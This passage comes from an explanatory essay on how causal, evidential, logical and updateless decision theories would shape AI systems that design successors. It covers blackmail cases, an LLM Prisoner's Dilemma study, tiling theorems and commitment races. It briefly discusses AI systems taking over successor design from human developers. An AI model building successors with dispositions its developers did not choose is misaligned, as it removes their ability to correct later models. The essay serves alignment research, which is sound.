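Six of the nine therefore behaved roughly as EDT recommends. Their written reasoning suggests they were pursuing their own payoff and seldom considered the other agent's welfare. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners will make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and so defected even at 100%, as a CDT agent would.

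Kundu and colleagues describe the pattern with a variable b, the chance that the other agent will switch strategy if you do. A shared strategy is stable if neither agent would gain by switching, given b. At b = 0, this is the standard condition for a Nash equilibrium, which treats the agents' choices as independent, as CDT does. At b = 1, the agents are effectively exact copies, and only the best strategy they can share is stable. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation becomes stable when b reaches one half.

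But the models weren't always responding to real evidence of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In later experiments, Gemini and Claude reacted even to scores made of random noise, and some models cooperated much less when the same information described how different the agents were rather than how similar. An EDT agent would care about how closely the choices were connected. When the instructions didn't mention similarity at all, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. This suggests that the models don't look for a connection between their own choice and the other agent's unless someone points it out. It doesn't show that they follow CDT, since an EDT agent would also defect against a stranger whose choice it thought was unrelated to its own.

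### Which of these would shape a successor?

A successor's dispositions depend on which examples the designer writes, which answers it rewards and which candidate it keeps. A designer's ability to apply a decision theory, or its stated support for one, doesn't guarantee that it will follow that theory when making these choices. A model that can correctly identify what CDT recommends can write training data for a causal agent or an LDT agent, whichever its developers ask for. A model that endorses EDT in a questionnaire might grade answers about blackmail without considering decision theory at all.

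A model's competence still limits what it can deliberately design. To build a successor with the exception that a CDT designer wants, the model has to work out which forecasts the design can influence. Its attitude toward the decision theories matters when it has some freedom and notices that the theories disagree.

Behavior in a game is closer to what we want to know than a model's answers are, but choosing an act in a Prisoner's Dilemma is different from choosing another agent's disposition. Even a committed CDT agent might build a successor that cooperates. Kundu and colleagues also didn't test Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, so we can't tell whether those models would behave as their answers suggest.

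A more direct test would have a model choose between two successors for Newcomb's problem, one that takes one box and one that takes both. The experimenters would vary whether the predictor had read only the model or would also read the successor. A CDT designer would choose the two-boxing successor when the predictor had read only the model. EDT and LDT designers that hadn't learned the prediction would choose the one-boxing successor in both cases.

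### What an LDT designer would build

A designer that follows logical decision theory (LDT) would build a successor that refuses threats, even from someone who had read the designer's code before the work began. Soares and Fallenstein explain that in the retro blackmail problem, such an agent installs a patch that makes it refuse blackmail because it expects the threatener's model of its original code to produce the same decision.

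The argument carries over to a separate successor, because a threatener who wants to predict the successor has to work out what the designer would build. Suppose he is right about this 90% of the time and makes his threat whenever he expects a payer. With the stakes of the stock-market case, an LDT designer calculates:

Build a refuser: 10% × $150 million = $15 million

Build a payer: 90% × $100 million = $90 million

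It builds the refuser. A CDT designer facing the same threatener holds the chance of a threat fixed, so it builds a payer.

The LDT designer's choice still depends on how well the threatener can predict it. With these stakes, a successor that refuses to pay is the better design only if the threatener predicts correctly more than 60% of the time. If he is only guessing, his prediction is unrelated to the design, so an LDT designer would build a successor that pays him.

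When threateners are accurate, though, an LDT designer has an easier job than a CDT designer. It wants the same disposition toward old and new threats, so it doesn't have to teach the successor to tell them apart. It also has no reason to reverse its training after someone copies an unfinished version. But it needs a way to judge how closely a threatener's reasoning is tied to its own. The connection is fairly clear when the threatener runs the designer's code, but much less clear when he relies on a rough description of it.

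### What an EDT designer would build

An EDT designer's choice depends on what it already knows about the threat. Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is unstable under self-modification in much the same way as CDT and for similar reasons. They don't give those reasons, but we can reconstruct them from evidential blackmail, in which a researcher sends a letter connected with a possible scandal.

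An EDT agent that designs its successor before any letter arrives would build one that refuses to pay. Its choice of design is not evidence about the scandal, and a successor that refuses would lose far less on average than one that pays. Yet the designer itself would pay if it received the letter, so it wants a successor that doesn't follow EDT, just as a CDT agent facing a new threat wants one that doesn't follow CDT.

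Suppose the letter has already arrived. Building a successor that pays would then be proof that there is no scandal, just as paying is for an EDT agent, so the designer builds one.

A CDT designer draws the line at what its design can influence, while an EDT designer draws it at what it has already learned. Suppose a blackmailer has read the designer's old code and may already have released his virus. As long as an EDT designer doesn't know whether he has, building a refuser is evidence that he hasn't. If he is right 90% of the time, the designer expects to lose $15 million with a refuser and $90 million with a payer, just as an LDT designer would, so it builds a refuser. Once it learns that the virus is out, a refuser would certainly lose $150 million and a payer only $100 million, so it builds a payer.

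The table shows how each designer's successor would respond, assuming the blackmailer predicts accurately from the designer's old code. The entries are inferences from how each theory evaluates a design.

| Designer | Blackmailer may have made his threat, but the designer doesn't know | Designer knows he has made his threat | Designer already has the letter about the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
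| EDT | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| LDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An EDT designer can therefore have a reason to avoid information. If it could check for the virus before finishing its successor, and found it, it would build a successor that pays. A blackmailer who foresaw this could safely release the virus. If the designer couldn't check until the successor was finished, it would build one that refuses, and an accurate blackmailer would leave it alone. The designer would therefore pay to avoid learning whether it has the virus until the successor is finished.

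Self-knowledge could cause the same problem. As Soares and Fallenstein note, the philosopher Eells argued in 1984 that an EDT agent that knows itself well enough will usually avoid choosing acts just because they would be good news, which helps with the smoking lesion. But a designer that understood its own code as well as the blackmailer did might work out what he had concluded. Its choice of design would then give it no new evidence about his forecast, so it would choose as a CDT designer does.

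To predict what present models would build, we would therefore need to know whether they are updateless, that is, whether they choose policies as updateless decision theory recommends. An EDT designer that was also updateless would refuse in all three columns of the table, as an LDT designer does. One member of the DTBench team knows of no case in which functional decision theory and an updateless version of EDT very clearly recommend different acts. Updatelessness affects the answer to only a few DTBench questions, such as evidential blackmail, but the benchmark's creators tentatively plan to add more and to score updatelessness separately.

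## What happens over several generations of successors?

A CDT designer wants every later generation to keep the cutoff it first set. They will keep it only if each generation inherits the rule for designing the next. If training fails to preserve that rule, the cutoff moves later, and some threateners who would have come too late can succeed.

### Three generations

According to Arbital, any agents that Son-of-CDT creates will share one "magic moment", when the original CDT agent first wrote code. The following example, which isn't a published case, illustrates that claim. Designer A follows CDT and designs B in January, and B designs C in June. In March, a blackmailer obtains B's code and works out from it exactly what kind of agent B will build. The stakes are the same as in the stock-market case.

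Suppose A got the successor it wanted, and B is Son-of-CDT. When B designs C, it chooses the design that would have been best from A's standpoint in January. The blackmailer hadn't yet read B's code then, so A's design could still influence what he would find. B therefore builds a C that refuses him. The blackmailer foresees this in March and makes no threat.

Now suppose that A's training was imprecise, so B is a plain CDT agent. By June the blackmailer has already made his forecast, and B treats it as fixed. B therefore builds a C that pays, for the same reason that the agent in retro blackmail declines the patch. The blackmailer foresaw this too, and he collects $100 million.

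The table shows how C would respond to blackmailers with different information, assuming that each predicts C correctly and that C knows which code the blackmailer read. The last column covers the case where training accidentally made B an LDT agent.

| Code the blackmailer read | B is Son-of-CDT | B is a plain CDT agent | B is an LDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, in December | C pays | C pays | C refuses |
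| B's, in March | C refuses | C pays | C refuses |
| C's, in July | C refuses | C refuses | C refuses |

If B is a plain CDT agent, the cutoff moves from January to June, which gives blackmailers five more months to gain leverage over C. If B could rewrite itself in February, it would shorten this period by becoming Son-of-CDT before the blackmailer read its code. But a present-day model can't rewrite itself at will, and may have no influence over later agents until its developers assign it to work on one.

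Training might also teach B to refuse blackmail without changing how it designs successors. If B learned from thousands of examples of refusing blackmail, but none involved designing another agent, it might refuse every blackmailer it met and still reason like a CDT agent when it designed C. Tests that put B through simulated blackmail wouldn't reveal the problem.

A designer that is separate from its successor can go on to design others. If A still follows CDT and designs another successor in September, that successor will have a September cutoff, while B's descendants keep the January one.

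The difference in expected loss grows with each generation. Suppose there is a 2% chance in each generation that a blackmailer reads the current model before it designs the next, predicts the result correctly and makes one threat. If training leaves every generation a plain CDT agent, the expected loss is $2 million per generation, or $20 million over ten. If every successor keeps A's cutoff, only a blackmailer who read A can succeed, and the expected loss is $2 million in total.

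Knowledge of A also becomes less useful with each generation. A blackmailer who has read only A must work out what A would build, then what that agent would build, and so on. Suppose he has a 90% chance of being right at each step, and any mistake leads him to threaten an agent that refuses. His chance of being paid is 66% after four steps and 59% after five, which is below the 60% he needs. When the cutoff moves with each generation, he can start from a recent model and has to predict only one step.

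However, the design rule has to survive every handover. If training preserves it 95% of the time, the chance that it survives ten handovers is about 60%. If the rule is lost, the resulting plain CDT agent will try to build a new Son-of-CDT, so the line won't be permanently unprotected. But the new cutoff will come after every forecast already made from earlier generations.

### How an early choice makes later agents updateless

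When B is Son-of-CDT, C follows a policy chosen by an agent that knew less than C does. This resembles the advance commitment that updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. One proposal is that the two ideas are the same.

The proposal starts from a difficulty in UDT. An agent can easily choose a policy without considering how a coin landed if it chooses before looking. Ignoring the result of a calculation is harder, because the agent may work out the answer while choosing the policy.

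A possible solution is to give the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing power. That part decides how the agent should respond to whatever it later works out with more power. The policy is in effect a program that the agent's more powerful future self runs, which makes that future self updateless relative to the limited agent's starting point.

A variant of the counterfactual mugging problem shows the effect. In the version Demski and colleagues describe, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she gives it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Suppose she replaces the coin with a digit of π that A can't calculate but B can. She will read C's code, ask C for $10 if the digit is odd, and give it $100 if the digit is even and C would have paid had it been odd.

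A thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, so it values a C that would pay at:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

A therefore wants C to be willing to pay. Suppose B calculates the digit before designing C and finds that it is odd. If B is a plain CDT agent, it concludes that paying would only lose $10, so it builds a C that refuses. If B is Son-of-CDT, it follows A's policy and builds a C that pays. C then loses $10 on a digit that could never have been even, but a line of agents that followed this policy over many such problems would gain $45 per problem on average.

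The proposal doesn't specify how the limited agent should choose the policy. If it uses CDT, its descendants will be updateless about what they learn later but will still mishandle earlier forecasts as CDT does. If it uses EDT, they will inherit a different starting point. Updateless successors can therefore preserve a flaw in the first agent's reasoning across generations.

### The race to commit early

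One objection to this proposal is that it's hard to say how long the limited agent should think before it commits. If it commits too soon, its probabilities may be badly wrong and lead it to choose a bad policy. But if it thinks too long, it may work out what other agents have committed to, then treat those commitments as fixed and adapt to them.

When several groups are building AI systems, each has an incentive to let its system think for less time than would otherwise be best. The system can then commit sooner, in the hope that the others will discover its commitment and give way. It also avoids learning about their commitments and having to give way itself.

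The number-naming game in the story of Funk-tunul gives an idea of the possible cost. Suppose each builder can have its system demand $9 million out of $10 million without looking at the other's plans, or take the time to look and respond. Two systems that look get $5 million each. If only one looks, it takes $1 million and the other gets $9 million. If neither looks, both get nothing. Let q be the probability that the other system looks. The values, in millions of dollars, are:

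Commit without looking: 9q

Look first: 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4q + 1

Committing without looking is better whenever q is above 20%. If each builder rushes 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing, and they average $1.8 million each instead of the $5 million they could each get if both took their time. These figures also leave out losses from policies chosen badly in a hurry.

The proposal's author acknowledged that he had not solved the problem of how long to think. He planned to treat the thinking time as an adjustable parameter and prove that an agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if that time is long enough. The proof would show what a solution could achieve, but it would not determine how long an agent should think.

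Another response is that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information. If it would refuse a lopsided demand whether or not it had heard of the demand, hearing of it does no harm, and other agents have no reason to commit to such demands. Learning could still do harm if another agent punished others for learning something, even when doing so hurt itself. But this response depends on each agent already having a good policy for dealing with the others. What a system learns while it is still working out its policy could influence that policy.

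### What the tiling theorems prove

A rule lasts through many generations only if each generation wants to keep it. Researchers call a property that persists in this way "tiling", because it repeats over time as a tile does across a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. An earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one given the chance, and a set of properties tiles if agents that have those properties trust their later versions.

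Early research concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Before such an agent activated a successor, it would want to prove that everything the successor could prove was true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, the agent can't prove that even its own reasoning is sound, let alone its successor's.

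A designer could avoid this problem by giving each successor a weaker logic than its own, but its descendants would then become less and less capable. The paper discusses two constructions that prevent this decline, which it calls clever but somewhat nonstandard. Each allows an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper also suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite, so that the new version can think differently but gains no new power to act.

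Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. They prove their simplest result for UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses a complete policy all at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, they consider another that produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act as though it had. If the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on behavior, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

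Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and so never has to trust a later self. They want a result for agents that can't predict in detail what their successors will do. UDT 1.0 is closer to this because it chooses each response separately.

But UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other self presses green is less than one in three, it will press red. An agent with this problem would have a reason to modify itself, so any theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

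The most developed theorem shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, under assumptions that include the following:

- Each modification changes exactly one response and can't force further modifications.
- Making a modification is exactly as good as pretending to make it and then giving the new response anyway.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, and can estimate how good its best later choice will be without knowing which choice that is.

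Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also call the restrictions on self-modification severe. A designer that builds a successor determines all of the successor's responses at once, including how it will design the next agent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a line of successive agents like A, B and C. The simpler theorem for UDT 1.1 allows chains of modifications, but only because the agent settles everything in advance.

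The fairness assumption also limits which threats the theorems cover. They apply to a blackmailer who acts only on how he expects his target to respond, but not to an LDT agent that accepts an even split from one successor and refuses it from an identical one because a CDT agent designed the second. And a theorem that rules out a strict preference for change still allows an agent to be indifferent between changing and staying the same. An indifferent designer might replace a disposition to refuse blackmail for some trivial reason, and its successor might then replace another disposition just as trivially.

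*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent can avoid dangerous self-modifications without a penalty for modifying itself. It assumes that what the agent observes next can depend on those modifications only through the acts they lead to. This excludes predictors, such as a blackmailer who reads the agent's code before deciding whether to send a demand.

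Later work has made some of the assumptions more realistic. The 2025 theorems treat self-modifications as a special class of acts that always work. *Understanding Trust project update*, a note from January 2026, describes an incremental improvement in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which instead gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This should suit trained systems better, since training can change a disposition that nobody meant to change.

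*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about estimating later choices. An error in the agent's estimate can increase its incentive to modify itself by at most the size of the error, and the average error shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. The argument still requires either assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or a commitment by the agent to keep exploring its environment.

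### The price of never changing

An agent that never wants to change its rule may also be unable to correct its mistakes. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) responds to the common claim that superintelligent agents will avoid various problems by being updateless. Soto sees building a successor as simply committing to a whole policy for the future. An agent that maximizes expected value can be sure of wanting a successor identical to itself only if it makes all its future decisions from the beliefs it has now. But the world is so complex that those beliefs will leave out a great deal, especially about other agents.

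*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows how costly this can be. A predictor asks for $100 every week because of how a single coin landed. If it had landed the other way, she would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week that it was disposed to give her the $100. Before the toss, the agreement is worth an average of $4,950 a week, so an agent using UDT keeps paying every week forever. After two years it has paid more than $10,000 because of an outcome it has long known didn't happen.

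The agent's initial beliefs can also be wrong. In another of Demski's examples, an agent starts out thinking it has a 50% chance of living in a world run by lizards, who reward agents for following ordinary, updating decision theories. The agent actually lives on Earth, but it may turn down good offers there because its policy would have pleased the lizards.

If A had started with a belief like this, its descendants could inherit the consequences. They would still learn from experience, since a policy can specify different acts for different observations, but they would keep judging policies by A's initial probabilities. Some defenders of UDT reply that a UDT agent can adopt an updating policy wherever that would do better. That's true, but the agent would still use the same initial beliefs to judge which policy is better.

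Demski therefore considers a compromise, which he calls eventual learning. The agent judges policies by the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, and that time gradually moves forward. The agent can keep a commitment for years without keeping it forever. In a similar arrangement, a small agent chooses policies for a larger one, and the small agent also keeps learning, but much more slowly than the larger one.

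Either arrangement would move the cutoff forward on purpose, which a patient threatener could exploit. If his threat stayed open longer than the delay, the agent would come to treat it as a settled fact and might then give in. A longer delay would protect better against threats but leave the agent acting on mistaken beliefs for longer. Soto thinks some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

### How urgent is the first designer's decision theory?

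The case for urgency rests on Soares and Fallenstein's argument that a CDT agent won't repair its own weakness. All the first designer's descendants can inherit that weakness, and imprecise training can add to it. Nobody can recall copies of a model's code that other people already hold, and a race to make commitments first could leave little time to correct the decision theory.

One critic replied that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that anyone who distrusts them has a problem even if the agent never replaces itself, because it will make many other decisions. On this view, Son-of-CDT needs no separate study.

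The reply is reasonable if trust is all or nothing, but trust can be partial. A CDT agent could have the right goals and choose well in nearly every situation, yet reject the patch against retro blackmail. People who knew this would have good reason to let it manage a portfolio but not to let it decide how its successors should respond to blackmail.

The same critic granted that a poor decision theory would do some harm but considered other problems far more pressing, such as making sure that an AI system searches for solutions and generalizes from limited data in ways that serve human aims. He thought failures of this kind were much more likely to be fatal by default. Every serious approach to AI safety would need to solve these problems, in his view, and progress in decision theory would hardly help. He also thought there was a reasonably good chance that a better understanding of AI systems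 built for particular tasks or acts would make problems like this one obsolete.

The urgency of the problem also depends on who chooses the successor's dispositions. In the three-generation example, A's exposure disappears if B turns out to be an LDT agent. A CDT designer would not choose an LDT successor, but human developers could deliberately do so at any generation. As long as they decide what each new model should be like, the first designer's decision theory doesn't determine that of every later model. The problem becomes much harder to correct once AI systems make those decisions themselves, so the deadline for correcting it is when they take over, even if models help to train other models before then.

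Research may not be ready by then. According to *seeking collaborators*, tiling results are a long way from offering concrete, non-obvious advice about real systems. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, says this work would produce relevant advice for language models if it goes well. Meanwhile, Demski is trying to guess that advice so that researchers can begin testing ideas on systems like today's.
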